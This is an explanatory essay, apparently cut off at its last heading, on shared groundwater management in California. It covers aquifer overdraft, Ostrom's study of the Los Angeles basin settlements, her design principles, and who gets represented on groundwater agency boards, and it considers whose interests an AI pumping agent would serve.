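# Whose values an AI agent serves when it manages a shared resource

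## Groundwater, shared resources and AI agents

Groundwater is water that fills the pores and cracks in rock and soil below the surface. One body of groundwater usually runs under many properties, so the people above share it. A farmer can let an AI agent decide how much to pump. The agent is a program that reads sensors and forecasts, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving every step.

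Suppose a farmer tells an AI agent to keep the cost of irrigation down. One night electricity is cheap, so the agent pumps more than usual. This reduces the farm's bill, but it also lowers the water level under the house next door, and the neighbour's shallow well may go dry. The agent has followed its instructions, but the neighbour had no part in giving them. The farms, towns and households that share the valley's water will disagree about whether the agent should have weighed the neighbour's well against the farmer's bill, and about who had the standing to tell it to.

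### How pumping at one well reaches another

An aquifer is a layer of rock or sediment that holds water and lets it through readily enough to feed a well. The water table is the top of the saturated zone. Rain and snowmelt refill the aquifer from above, a process called recharge. Groundwater moves at speeds ranging from several metres a day in some permeable materials to a few centimetres a century in others, according to *Aquifers and Groundwater* by the United States Geological Survey (USGS). Pumping can therefore lower the water table briefly or for decades, depending on the ground.

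A pump first lowers the water in and around its own well. Water then flows in from the surrounding ground, which lowers the level further out and forms a funnel-shaped water surface centred on the well, called the cone of depression. The Groundwater Project's *Groundwater and Wells* describes how, if pumping continues, the cone spreads until the water flowing into it balances the water leaving through the pump. Where the cone reaches a stream, some of that inflow is stream water. The water level in a neighbour's well inside the cone drops even if the neighbour has changed nothing.

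A well goes dry when the water drops below its pump intake. The owner can then lower the pump, deepen the well, drill a new one, buy water from elsewhere or stop using the water, and the Groundwater Project's *Some Effects of Storage Depletion* counts all of these as costly. In California, irrigation wells are typically deeper than domestic wells and have stronger pumps, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *California's Groundwater Semi-Annual Update* (2026). Irrigators can therefore lower the water table more than households can, and they often run out later.

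*Ground-Water Depletion Across the Nation* (USGS, 2003) compares the water in a whole aquifer to money in a bank account. Recharge is the deposit, stored water is the balance, and the water that leaves through springs, streams and plants is the natural withdrawal. Pumped water must come from more recharge, less flow to springs and streams, or less stored water. Overdraft means pumping more than the aquifer regains over a period of years, so that the stored water keeps shrinking.

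Overpumping an aquifer can do more than dry up wells. As the water table falls, every pump above the aquifer has to lift water further and uses more power. Near a coast, fresh groundwater often rests on a wedge of salt water, and pumping can draw the salt inland. When water levels fall far enough, layers of clay in the aquifer collapse, and the land can sink. A farm can make up for a careless week of pumping by pumping less later, but this does not restore the storage space lost when clay collapses. Some parts of California have sunk by more than 30 feet over the past century or so. The California Department of Water Resources notes that clay can go on compacting after water levels have stopped falling.

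### Why each user gains from overdraft

A groundwater basin, an area of connected underground water that people manage as one unit, is a standard example of a common-pool resource. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) applies that term to any resource from which it is especially costly to exclude users, and of which each user's take leaves less for the others. Groundwater qualifies because anyone who owns land above it can drill, and the water they pump is no longer available to others. A private reservoir behind a locked gate does not qualify, because its owner can keep other users out.

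In an invented example, ten equal farms share one aquifer, and one of them considers pumping an extra 100 acre-feet this year. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres.) The extra water would earn that farm $10,000, but it would also lower the water table and add $1,500 to each of the ten farms' power bills. The farm that pumps would come out $8,500 ahead, but the other nine would lose $13,500 between them, leaving the ten together $5,000 poorer.

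Extra pumping is worth $8,500 to each farm, whatever its neighbours do. If all ten farms pump more, each earns $10,000 but pays ten times $1,500, which leaves it $5,000 worse off than if none had. In general, let *b* be the benefit to the user who pumps, *c* the cost to every user and *n* the number of users. A self-interested user pumps whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and the group loses whenever *b* is less than *nc*. When *b* is between *c* and *nc*, self-interested users pump even though the group loses, and this range widens as more users join.

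The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users of a commons cannot escape this logic. Ostrom and colleagues disagree, because many groups of users have made rules that protected their resource for generations. They trace Hardin's mistake to a model in which every user is selfish, ignores norms and thinks only of the short run. Some people do behave like that, they write, but others cooperate once they trust that nobody will exploit them. An agent told only to cut one farm's costs fits Hardin's model better than most farmers do. It would find the $8,500 every time. If its designers had told it to count the costs of all ten farms, the same program with the same data would have found a loss of $5,000 and left the pump off.

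### California's law and its groundwater today

The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) of 2014 created California's first comprehensive statewide framework for managing groundwater. It leaves management to local public bodies called groundwater sustainability agencies (GSAs), which now number more than 250. The act applies in full to the 94 of the state's 515 basins that officials rank as high or medium priority. Local agencies must have a plan to bring each of these basins into balance without causing any of six listed harms, including sinking land and falling water levels. The deadline is 2040 for critically overdrafted basins and 2042 for the rest. The state's Department of Water Resources reviews the plans, and the State Water Resources Control Board can step in where local agencies fail. By February 2025 the department had found seven high-priority basins out of compliance,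 according to its *California's Groundwater* (2026).

Much depends on these plans. Groundwater supplies about 41% of the state's water in an average year and almost 60% in a dry one, and about 8.5 million people live in towns that have no other source of drinking water.

The newest statewide figures cover the water year from October 2024 to September 2025. Agencies in 101 basins reported that users pumped about 12.8 million acre-feet of groundwater, up from 11.5 million the year before. Those basins account for over 90% of the groundwater that California uses, according to the California Department of Water Resources (2026). Water managers deliberately put 1.1 million acre-feet back underground, and storage fell by about 1.5 million. Natural recharge and seepage from irrigated fields must therefore have replaced roughly 10 million acre-feet, so how much pumping a basin can sustain in a given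 year depends heavily on the weather.

The long-term trend is a better test of overdraft than the change over a single year. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, water levels barely changed in 71% of monitored wells. Nearly half stood at least five feet higher than in 2015, when the state was in the middle of a severe drought. But over the 20 years to 2025, the level fell in 45% of wells and rose in only about 10%. About 3,100 square miles of land sank by more than a tenth of a foot in the latest year, compared with about 2,200 the year before. Californians reported 106 dry wells, down from 1,383 in the drought year 2022, although the California Department of Water Resources warns that reporting is voluntary and probably misses many.

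### What an agent might do, and for whom

An agent could have any of three jobs in a basin like these. It could run one user's wells. It could advise a public agency by comparing plans and recommending one to the officials who decide. Or it could itself set each user's allocation, the limit on how much that user may pump.

Working prototypes can run one user's irrigation. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes a field trial in which a learned controller ran the sprinklers of six almond trees for 15 days. The controller was trained by trial and error in a simulator, because training on real trees at one decision a day would have taken 384 years. It used 9.52% less water than a common method that replaces the water the weather has just removed from the soil, and it did not harm the trees.

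A newer system, described in *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model propose each day's irrigation from data on soil, crop and weather. A numerical model of the soil then calculates the effects, and fixed rules choose the final amount from a short list of options. The language model can revise its proposal but cannot loosen the system's limits. When tested on past records from fields in Michigan, Texas and Colorado, the system called for about half as much irrigation as the historical schedules, but it has not yet been used to irrigate a crop.

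Neither system switched a well on or off, but on a farm that irrigates from its own well, a decision about irrigation is also a decision about pumping. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) simulates several such users at once. Language models play farmers who choose how many fields to irrigate, given the water they expect, last season's yield and the income they need to live on. The researchers also tell each model to be an altruistic, balanced or rational farmer, so a farmer's regard for the neighbours comes from text the researchers wrote.

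Much of the data and modeling an AI agent would need to advise a groundwater agency already exists. California's local agencies use groundwater models and accounting platforms, and the number of monitoring sites that transmit their readings automatically rose from 100 to nearly 300 between 2022 and 2025. Letting an agent set allocations would be a much larger step, because public agencies and courts hold the power to limit a landowner's pumping, and one of them would have to delegate it. The firmest evidence on both advising and setting allocations comes from the people who do these jobs now. As Ostrom and colleagues pointed out in 1999, better technology for measuring a resource can inform decisions about it but cannot replace them.

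An agent's *objective* is the quantity it tries to raise or lower, together with the limits it must respect. Ding's controller, for example, tries to use as little water as possible while keeping the soil moist enough for the trees but not so wet that it harms their roots. A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it takes. An *affected party* is anyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not that person can instruct it. The farmer with the cheap electricity is both a principal and an affected party, while the neighbour is only an affected party. If an agent advises a GSA, the GSA is its principal and every pumper in the basin is an affected party, including those who voted against the GSA's board.

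An agent's objective can leave out an affected party without anyone intending harm. The almond controller's objective has no term for the aquifer or for other users. The soil model of Liu and colleagues covers only rain, irrigation, evaporation and drainage in the root zone, and the controller looks 24 hours ahead, whereas clay compacts over years. Both systems save water, which will often help the neighbours. But part of the water that a farm over-applies seeps back down, and USGS lists irrigation water among the sources of recharge, so applying a tenth less water can cut the farm's net take from the aquifer by less than a tenth. The owner might also use the saved water to plant more trees. Saving water on one farm is therefore not certain to protect a neighbour's well unless the objective accounts for that well.

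### An example basin

An invented basin can show how the choice of objective matters. An orchard company, a group of small farms and a town with household wells all pump from it. Its sustainable yield is 60,000 acre-feet a year, which is the amount they can pump in total over the long run without causing the harms the rules forbid.

| User | Present use (thousand acre-feet a year) | Value of water ($ per acre-foot) | Value of present use ($ million a year) |
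|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard company | 50 | 400 | 20.00 |
| Small farms | 25 | 250 | 6.25 |
| Town with household wells | 15 | 1,000 | 15.00 |
| All users | 90 | | 41.25 |

Users pump 90,000 acre-feet a year and the yield is 60,000, so the overdraft is 30,000, a third of the pumping. That proportion is realistic for a stressed basin. In the Tule subbasin, in the southern Central Valley, users pumped about 528,000 acre-feet in the 2025 water year and storage fell by 168,000, or 32% of the pumping. A single year's fall does not establish overdraft, however.

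For simplicity, the example assumes that every acre-foot is worth the same to a given user. In a real town, drinking water is worth far more than water for lawns. The dollar figures are also based on what water earns or what its users would pay for it, which is one disputable measure of how much it matters to them.

Pumping has to fall by 30,000 acre-feet a year to balance the basin. The small farms use only 25,000 and the town only 15,000, so any plan that spares the orchard company must take water from both.

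## How pumpers near Los Angeles made their own rules

In the 1940s, pumpers near Los Angeles, like the users of the example basin, were taking more water than their basins could sustain and disagreed about who should take less. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how they settled the dispute. In her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), she followed the users of one coastal basin. In *Governing the commons* (1990), she compared that basin and its neighbours with shared pastures, forests, fisheries and canals around the world. The research that grew out of the dissertation won her the Nobel Prize for Economics in 2009 (Porse, 2015, *The hard work of sustainable groundwater management*).

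Blomquist (1992) argued in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* that California's groundwater was managed locally, in ways that differed from one basin to the next. This contradicted some commentators, who had concluded that the state had no groundwater management because it had no statewide groundwater law at the time.

### A law that rewarded pumping

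Under California law, users gained rights to groundwater largely by pumping it. Landowners who used the water on their own land above the basin had to share any shortage in proportion. Appropriators, mostly cities and water companies that delivered water to other people's land, could take only the surplus the landowners left, and earlier appropriators had priority over later ones. But an appropriator who openly took water for more than five years when there was no surplus gained a "prescriptive" right, which outranked those of the landowners and the other appropriators.

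Pumpers couldn't tell which kind of right they were building up, because nobody knew how much water the basin regained or how much everyone else pumped. A landowner who sued too early would pay for a case and win nothing, but one who waited too long might already have lost the right. Ostrom reports that lawyers therefore told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping later. Any water a user left in the ground might also go to a rival. An AI agent instructed to secure its owner's future supply would have had the same reasons to pump more.

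### The Raymond Basin

The Raymond Basin covers about 40 square miles inland, beneath Pasadena and its neighbours. Its users had 140 wells by about 1900, according to the Arroyo Seco Foundation's *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication*, and from 1913 they pumped out more water than the basin regained. Pasadena pumped as much as all the others together. It first tried to solve the problem alone, by spreading floodwater over gravel from 1914 so that the water would sink in, although other pumpers shared the benefit. In the 1930s it tried and failed to negotiate a joint cut in pumping, and in 1937 it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other users.

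The court asked the state's water engineers to examine the basin. In 1943 they reported that users were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, while the safe yield, the basin's average long-term supply, was 21,900. Pumping had to fall by 7,500 acre-feet, or about a quarter. The users now had one set of figures to argue from. If they failed to agree, the race would no longer simply go on as it had before the lawsuit. A judge would divide the water, and nobody could predict which kind of right the judge would put first.

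Ostrom illustrates the bargain with rounded figures, in which total pumping has to fall from 30,000 to 22,000 acre-feet.

| Outcome | Landowners (acre-feet a year) | Appropriators (acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping before the cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge puts appropriators first | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge puts landowners first | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

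If the two verdicts were equally likely, a trial would leave the landowners with 8,000 acre-feet on average and the appropriators with 14,000. Under the proportional cut, the landowners got slightly more than that and the appropriators slightly less, but both groups avoided a long trial and the risk of the worst verdict.

Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping by the same proportion. One lawyer represented 16 of them, which helped. To fit their agreement to the law, they declared that each had gained a prescriptive right against all the others. The judge adopted the agreement in December 1944 and appointed the state's engineers as watermaster, the official who monitors how much each party pumps. Users who found the cut hard could lease or buy rights from others. One company that never signed appealed the judgment, but the California Supreme Court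 upheld it in 1949.

### The West Basin

The West Basin, which covers about 170 square miles beside the Pacific, was a harder case. Ostrom counted 310 enterprises pumping there in 1945. Ten oil companies took 36% of the water and 21 private water companies took about 30%. About 250 farms, cemeteries, golf courses and other users together took about 10%.

Between 1941 and 1945, pumping rose from about 52,000 to 75,000 acre-feet a year. The water table near the coast fell below sea level, and salt water flowed in. By the mid-1940s, grass was dying in parks and school grounds that used well water. Each firm could see the level falling in its own wells but regarded the other firms as competitors and told them as little as possible. Many inland users believed salt was a problem only for the beach towns.

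In 1943, nine coastal cities arranged a joint study with the U.S. Geological Survey and the county's flood control district. The investigators reported in 1944 that seawater had entered wells all along the coast and that no natural barrier would stop it from moving inland. The main users then founded the West Basin Water Association. It held open meetings, paid for technical studies and sent its members a weekly newsletter, whose motto was "let there be no surprises, either pleasant or unpleasant".

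In October 1945, a city and two water companies sued the other users, hoping to repeat the Raymond settlement. One member of the committee that had recommended a lawsuit thought they had sued too soon and delayed the outcome by several years. The state's engineers did not report until 1952, partly because they had to reconstruct the pumping history of hundreds of users. Meanwhile, users kept racing to pump water, and Ostrom suspected the lawsuit had made the race worse. By 1952 they were taking 90,000 acre-feet a year, and the engineers recommended cutting that by two thirds, to 30,000.

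Even users who had wanted a cut objected to one of that size. Replacing the lost groundwater with imported water would have cost them at least $600,000 more a year. The association appointed a committee of six lawyers and five engineers to find terms that most users could accept. While the state's engineers had estimated what the basin could supply, the committee's engineers estimated that users could soon give up 25% to 30% of their groundwater without serious economic damage.

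The committee also had to choose which year's pumping records would determine each user's share. Rights added up to about 44,000 acre-feet on the 1944 records and 64,000 on the 1949 records. The committee chose 1949, which made the agreement easier to accept but rewarded users who had increased their pumping during the lawsuit. The California Water Service Company, which had helped bring the case, had not increased its pumping since 1944 and so lost part of its share. It refused to sign but kept to its limit.

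The agreement bound no one until users with 80% of the rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. It reached that threshold in November 1954. In the first year, water levels rose five to ten feet through most of the basin.

The inland city of Hawthorne also refused to sign and increased its pumping. Its officials argued that a city's need for water should come before industry's, and that the agreement favoured industrial users. By 1960 Hawthorne was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year above its share. In 1961 the judge made the settlement binding on everyone, and Hawthorne lost its appeal. The judgment divided the water by past use, so a household's supply had no priority over a refinery's. The case had lasted 18 years and cost about $3 million, ten times as much as the Raymond case.

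### The part that imported water played

The judgment allowed 99 parties to pump about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the state engineers' figure for the safe yield. The parties could pump this much because they had found other water. Users of a basin with no outside supply would have had to cut back far more. Residents of the coastal towns had voted in 1947 to create a district to import Colorado River water, and deliveries began in 1949. By 1963 the area imported 196,000 of the about 255,000 acre-feet it used each year. Engineers also injected fresh water into a line of wells along the coast to keep seawater out. In 1959 voters created a replenishment district, which charges users for each acre-foot they pump and spends the money on water to refill the West Basin and the neighbouring Central Basin.

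In 1965 Ostrom wrote that the programme had met its physical goals but was not economically optimal, because pumpers still did not fully account for the costs they imposed on others. By 1990 she was more favourable, citing Blomquist's estimates that water in the West Basin cost about $236 per acre-foot in 1985 and would have cost about $739 if imported water had replaced all the groundwater. But a year after California passed SGMA, Porse warned that success in one place does not guarantee it elsewhere.

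The settlements also owed something to the state. Pumpers wrote their own terms, but state engineers supplied the figures, the state paid a third of the watermaster's costs, and a judge bound the users who refused to sign. Pasadena's neighbours had turned down a joint cut in pumping when they faced no threat of a worse verdict. Blomquist's book *Dividing the Waters* (1992), which covers eight basins in southern California, credits voluntary action by pumpers rather than state intervention, according to a history by the replenishment district (WRD) itself.

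### Why a similar lawsuit failed in San Bernardino County

In 1966 the Mojave Water Agency went to court to settle groundwater rights across a large desert region northeast of Los Angeles. It hired a lawyer who had worked on the West Basin case. The Mojave case had been suspended by 1974, and nobody had limited pumping there when Ostrom wrote in 1990.

Fifteen groundwater basins lie beneath San Bernardino County, some of them connected. People disagreed about whether to treat the region as one basin or many, whether all of it was in overdraft, and whether some pumpers had stronger rights than others. In 1964 the state's engineers denied that two of the large subbasins were in overdraft, while the agency called overdraft in the Mojave River basins an "unquestionable fact".

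Ostrom thought people on both sides of these disputes had coherent arguments, but the agency's staff acted as if each question had only one legitimate answer. They sought a settlement with users who pumped at least 500 acre-feet a year, although the region had a vast number of smaller pumpers. Users had no association where they could argue the matter out. Large pumpers fought small ones, industry fought agriculture, and officials faced several recall elections.

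The agency had copied the lawsuit without the years of discussion that went with it. The county was also much larger and more varied than the West Basin, so the case might have failed even with an association. Still, an AI adviser with one objective for the whole region could fail in the same way, because its designers would have to assume answers to the questions in dispute.

### Three levels of rules

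Ostrom sorts the rules for a shared resource into three levels. *Operational rules* govern daily use, such as how much each user may pump. *Collective-choice rules* govern how people make and change the operational rules. *Constitutional-choice rules* determine who may take part in those decisions and what procedure they must follow.

Users of the West Basin worked at all three levels. Each user's pumping limit was an operational rule. The requirement that users holding 80% of the rights sign before the limits took effect was a collective-choice rule. They worked at the constitutional level when they designed the replenishment district. They feared that the larger Central Basin would dominate its board, so they asked that each of the board's five electoral divisions include land from both basins.

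Operational rules are usually easier to change than the deeper ones. Users with no say in the deeper rules can only do their best within rules others have made.

An AI agent that runs a well acts at the operational level. One that advises an agency on a new pumping limit takes part in collective choice, and one that decides who counts as a user makes a constitutional decision. A designer can give an agent authority at one level and withhold it at the next, as Liu and colleagues did with their irrigation system. The boundary between levels is easy to miss. The West Basin committee's choice of 1949 over 1944 as the base year for pumping records added about 19,000 acre-feet of rights and changed who held them, even though choosing a base year looks like a technical task.

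### Eight design principles

Ostrom also examined systems for sharing pastures, forests and irrigation water that had lasted for generations, some for centuries. Their operational rules had little in common, so she looked for more general features. She proposed eight "design principles", which she called speculative, and judged that the arrangements in the Los Angeles basins met all of them. She had studied those basins long before she wrote the list, so they illustrate the principles more than they independently test them.

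A shared resource needs clear boundaries, so that everyone knows who may use it and where it ends. The West Basin judgment named the parties with rights, and newcomers had to buy rights before they could pump. The edge of the basin was harder to settle, because when West Basin users cut back and Central Basin users did not, groundwater that had flowed west began to flow east. An agent would need a list of the users it must consider and a map of everywhere its pumping has an effect, including any places beyond its principal's land.

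Limits should suit local conditions, and users who take more should contribute more. The West Basin committee chose a cut in pumping that local users could bear, and the replenishment district charges for each acre-foot pumped. An agent should likewise follow limits based on conditions in its basin, and its objective should include the costs its pumping causes.

Collective choice means that most people affected by the operational rules should be able to help change them. The pumpers did this through their association and the replenishment district. If an agent proposes a limit, the people affected would need the power to amend or reject it, and the agent should not be able to adopt it alone.

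The people who monitor the users and the resource should be users themselves or answer to the users. Each year, every party in the Los Angeles basins receives a list of what all the others pumped. The users pay two thirds of the watermaster's costs and can ask the court for a replacement. An agent that pumps would have to report to a monitor outside its owner's control. If an agent does the monitoring, the users should be able to replace it.

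Penalties should start small and grow with the offence, a principle called graduated sanctions. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for several years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied. An agent that counts only money would ignore such publicity and treat a small fine as a cost of pumping more. Its designers should therefore make the pumping limit a constraint that it cannot trade against profit.

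Users of a shared resource need quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. The Los Angeles pumpers had regular meetings and could return to court, although the West Basin lawsuit was neither quick nor cheap. An AI agent would have to record the reasons for its decisions, and someone would need the power to suspend a decision while it is disputed, because a later ruling can't restore clay that has collapsed from overpumping.

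Outside authorities should not challenge users' right to make their own rules. California's courts upheld the pumpers' settlements, and in 1955 the legislature passed a law that let them create the replenishment district. By the same reasoning, an AI agent introduced by a state agency should have no authority to override limits that users have lawfully agreed on.

Where a resource is part of a larger system, nested layers of organisation should share the work. The replenishment district raises money and buys water, the county puts the water underground, and the watermaster checks pumping. An agent in this system would need a narrow task and have to obey limits set by the layers above it. If one agent set the limits, enforced them and judged disputes about them, no other body could correct its mistakes.

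### How well the principles hold up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had evaluated the principles since 1990. They scored each study from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73, but the nine theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence.

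They also coded 77 cases of communities managing a resource, recording whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Many studies lacked some of this information, so the number of cases varies from row to row.

| Feature | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
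| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Ways to resolve conflict | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
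| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested organisations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but nested organisations. Accountable monitors had the strongest association with success. This matters for AI agents because it suggests that a monitor is much less useful if the users cannot hold it to account.

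The evidence has limits. The reviewers relied on each author's judgement of which principles were present, and 60 of the 91 studies had set out to evaluate the principles, so some authors may have looked harder for them where management had succeeded. The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. One study of Indian forests found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them in response to the damage. Too few cases covered all eight principles for the reviewers to test them together.

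Most of the studies concerned forests, fisheries and irrigation. One compared three groups that irrigated with groundwater, and found that users who monitored the aquifer themselves shared more information than users who relied on outside authorities. Partly for this reason, Cox and colleagues reworded the monitoring principle to cover both the users and the resource. They were unsure whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community. None of their cases involved AI agents, so applying the principles to agents is an extrapolation, and it is riskiest where a principle works by building trust between people, which Cox and colleagues regard as the main purpose of the list.

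### Power and excluded users

Some critics object that a group can follow the principles on paper while its most powerful members make the decisions. For instance, users may have a formal right to change the rules while local elites or outside officials control the meetings. Others object that Ostrom treats a community as a single body and overlooks conflict within it. The boundary principle has drawn the most criticism. In parts of the African Sahel, herding groups share overlapping areas and negotiate access as they need it, so a fixed list of users could exclude people with real but occasional claims.

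Cox and colleagues reply that these critics do not show that genuine participation does harm. They accept that the principles are incomplete and recommend combining them with a diagnosis of each case instead of applying them as a blueprint. They also reworded the second principle so that rules must fit social as well as environmental conditions.

These replies defend the principles as an account of what keeps a resource going, but they are less convincing about who benefits. The review counted a case as a success if the community managed its resource well over the long term, and a community can do that while some of its members lose access.

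In the West Basin, 19 users pumped about 85% of the water, and the 80% requirement was based on shares of water rather than the number of users. If their rights matched their pumping, those 19 could have put the agreement into force alone, although 46 users signed. By 1963 only 77 of the 310 enterprises remained, largely because water suppliers had merged and many farmers had stopped pumping. The growth of Los Angeles would probably have displaced many of those farms anyway, and users who held water rights could sell them. But a farm worker who lost a job when the pumping stopped had no water right to sell. Ostrom's principles call for clear boundaries around the users but include no test for who counts as a user, a question that agencies managing groundwater under SGMA also face.

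Some communities protect their most vulnerable members. Cox and colleagues describe irrigation systems in Peru and New Mexico whose users share water in proportion to their land or crops in normal years, but guarantee every household enough to live on when water is scarce. Ostrom's principles allow such a guarantee but do not require it. In the example basin, a one-third cut for everyone would take 5,000 acre-feet a year from the town. An agent could follow all eight principles and still enforce that cut after the town's household wells had gone dry.

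## Who is represented when groundwater rules are set

The pumpers near Los Angeles negotiated on their own behalf, and California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) largely exempts their basins because courts had already divided the water. Where the act applies in full, a groundwater sustainability agency (GSA) sets the pumping limits. A farm or household that wants a different limit has to influence that agency, and some users can do that much more easily than others.

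### How an agency forms

The *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, and related provisions* allows only a local public agency with responsibility for water supply, water management or land use to become a groundwater sustainability agency (GSA). Cities, counties and water districts qualify, but environmental groups and associations of growers or household well owners do not.

The agency publishes a notice, holds a public hearing and then decides for itself whether to manage the groundwater, under the law reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 10723* (2019). The Department of Water Resources posts the decision, which takes effect after 90 days unless another agency claims some of the same area. In that case, the decision can't take effect until the other agency withdraws or changes its claim, as an opinion from the California Courts explains. Agencies can also combine by contract. A private water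 company may join them but gains no public powers, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Water Code* (2025). The law presumes that the county will manage any area left over, the State Water Board notes.

California let local bodies decide who would control the groundwater sustainability agencies (GSAs) and where their boundaries would run. *The Water District and the State* (Owen, 2024) describes how water districts took on this role. These are public bodies that in rural areas mainly deliver water to farms. In the San Joaquin Valley, which has the state's largest farming area and its worst groundwater problems, most of the land is now within GSAs that water districts formed, alone or with others.

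### Who sits on the board

A GSA's board usually consists of people from its member bodies, and those bodies choose their leaders in different ways. In some water districts, only landowners can vote or serve, and each has one vote for every dollar's worth of land. In most irrigation districts, any registered voter who lives there can vote, but only landowners can serve as directors. In cities and counties, residents can both vote and serve.

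Owen gave these three arrangements scores of 1, 5 and 10 and averaged them across the seats on each GSA's board. A board with three members from landowner-only districts, two from irrigation districts and two from a county would score (3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 7, or 4.71. The resulting map shows that landowner-dominated bodies have major roles in most of the state's basins, and in many areas they are the main or only local bodies in charge. Even residents who are eligible to vote may rarely do so, because a district need not hold an election for an uncontested seat.

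In 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld land-weighted voting in the Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District, in a case reproduced on FindLaw. Landowners, a tenant farmer who also owned land, and other residents had challenged it. The usual defence is that a water district resembles a company, in which those who pay the most have the most votes. That argument is reasonable for a body that only delivers water to its customers, but much weaker for one that also regulates the aquifer under people it has never served. Those people also bear a loss if their wells go dry. Owen points out that the court's decision allows land-weighted voting but does not require it, so the legislature could end it.

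Extending the vote changes who can be outvoted, but it doesn't protect them. Suppose the farms in the example basin form a landowner district and land value follows water use. The orchard company would have two thirds of the votes and could outvote all the small farms together. If every resident of the basin had one vote instead, the town would probably win, and it could make the farms absorb the whole 30,000 acre-foot cut.

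Some landowners have created new districts to gain seats. Five such districts formed in direct response to SGMA, according to *Managing Groundwater with Small Farms in Mind* (2026), by the University of California Small Farms Network and Community Alliance with Family Farmers. By contrast, the agreement that created the Salinas Valley's GSA lets disadvantaged communities and environmental groups nominate board members, alongside farmers and a private water utility. (California law calls a community disadvantaged if its median household income is below 80% of the state's.) Such arrangements seem uncommon. The researcher Linda Estelí Méndez Barrientos found that only 12% of 260 GSAs had representation from tribes, disadvantaged communities or small farms outside the irrigation districts, according to Estuary News.

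### What it means to consider an interest

A GSA must consider the interests of people even if they have no seat on it. The State of California's *Water Code Section 10723.2* requires it to "consider the interests of all beneficial uses and users of groundwater", including farmers, household well owners, public water systems and environmental users. One speaker at a legal panel took this to mean that a GSA "is supposed to act on behalf of everybody" (Maven's Notebook, *Panel discussion emerging legal issues in SGMA implementation*, 2018).

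According to the State Water Board's *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act Stakeholder Inclusion*, the law requires a groundwater sustainability agency to keep a list of interested people and send them notices, explain in writing how they can take part, hold a public hearing before it adopts a plan, and describe its outreach in the plan. The agency must also provide translation where many of the people it serves do not speak English. The document lists evening meetings and special efforts to reach small farms only as suggestions.

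The *NGO Analysis of 2020 GSPs for Key Beneficial Users* (2021) quotes a regulation that requires state officials reviewing a plan to ask whether these interests "have been considered". The requirement has some effect. Owen cites a state review that faulted the Tulare Lake plan for letting pumpers deplete the upper part of the aquifer without saying how anyone would repair or replace the wells that went dry. But no rule guarantees any group a particular result. A GSA can hear a household's objection, record it accurately and still adopt a limit that leaves the household's well dry. By contrast, some Australian water plans must not reduce the protection that specified groups already have.

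### Four positions a party can hold

A *vote* means helping to choose the people who make the rules, or being one of them. A *right to be consulted* requires the agency to give notice and listen. *Protection by a rule* limits what the agency may decide, whoever controls its board. Someone with none of these depends on other people's goodwill. One party can have more than one of them, and a formal right may have little effect in practice.

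| Party | Vote | Right to be consulted | Protection by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large growers | Yes, often in proportion to their land | Yes | Existing water rights; water-level limits if their wells are deep enough |
| Small farms | Few votes for owners; none for tenants in landowner districts | Yes, but notices often go only to the landowner | Same as for large growers, though many have shallower wells |
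| Towns | Yes, if a city or county has a seat | Yes | Water-level limits in some plans |
| Household well owners | Through a county seat, or a few votes in a landowner district | Yes | Existing water rights; water-level limits in some plans |
| Tribes | Only by agreement with local agencies | Yes | Federally reserved water rights |
| Ecosystems | No | Only through people who speak for them | Water-level limits in a few plans |
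| Future users | No | No | The act's 50-year planning period |

The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) leaves existing water rights unchanged, which protects anyone who owns land above a basin. But a right to pump is of little use to a household whose well no longer reaches the water. A city can form its own groundwater sustainability agency (GSA), while a poor settlement outside city limits usually has to rely on the county. Owen notes that many residents also live outside the boundaries of the agency whose decisions affect their water level, so they can't vote in its elections even if everyone living within those boundaries can.

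Federally recognised tribes are governments, and they may join in planning by agreement while keeping their own regulatory authority. Every GSA must respect federally reserved water rights in full, and federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. This is stronger protection than any other party in the table has, but it covers only holders of reserved rights.

Future users depend entirely on the act's definition of sustainable management, which is management that can continue for 50 years without causing any of the six harms. But today's board decides how much damage counts as "significant and unreasonable", and people who need the water after those 50 years have only the last of the four positions.

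A person alive today can be in a similar position. A tenant who farms rented land may have no vote in the district and never see the notice that went to the landlord. The farmer has a legal right to be consulted, but the agency may not know the farmer exists.

### What the plans protect

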